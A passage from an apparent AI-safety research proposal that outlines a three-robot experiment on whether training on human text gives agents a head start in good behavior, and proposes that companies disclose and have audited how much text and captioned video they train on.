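Rating 20,000 comparisons would take about 22 hours, but building the simulated homes and people would take much longer. This is probably a year's work for a team of four or five, with a computing budget in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Real robots would cost more and could come later.

If the vision-language robot needed far fewer comparisons, or behaved much better in the new situations, that would be direct evidence that human text gives developers a head start. If all three robots did equally well, that would be evidence against the essay's claim, and there would be less reason to worry about text-light agents in particular. If the robot trained on video of people matched the vision-language robot and the third did worse, developers could get much of the benefit by choosing footage carefully, but agents like Ineffable's, which would learn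 from neither text nor people, would still lack it.

Researchers should also keep training all three robots to finish chores faster and record how quickly their good behavior disappears. If it disappeared equally fast in each, even a real head start from text would be of little use in a robot that keeps learning after deployment.

### Disclosure of text in training data

The easiest of the three proposals is for companies to report how they trained each model, which requires no experiments. A company would report how many hours of video and how many words of text it used, what share of the video had captions or speech, and whether people or a language model wrote the captions. It would also report whether any part of the agent, such as its reward model, started from a language model. The company should already have most of this information, so the work might take a few days per model.

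An outside auditor could check the figures by watching a random sample of clips. With 1,000 clips, the auditor could estimate a caption rate of 10% to within about 2 percentage points. Ineffable may have no such data, because its agents will generate their own experience. A company like that could instead describe its simulations, including the reward and whether the agent ever meets anyone it could hurt without losing points.

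If AMI Labs turned out to train its agents on large amounts of text, *P* would fall, and more of the existing safety research would apply to them. If it used almost none, the first two studies would become urgent. If a company refused to say how much text it used, regulators couldn't tell which safety tests apply to its agents. They could reasonably make disclosure a condition of public money, starting with the kind Ineffable has received.
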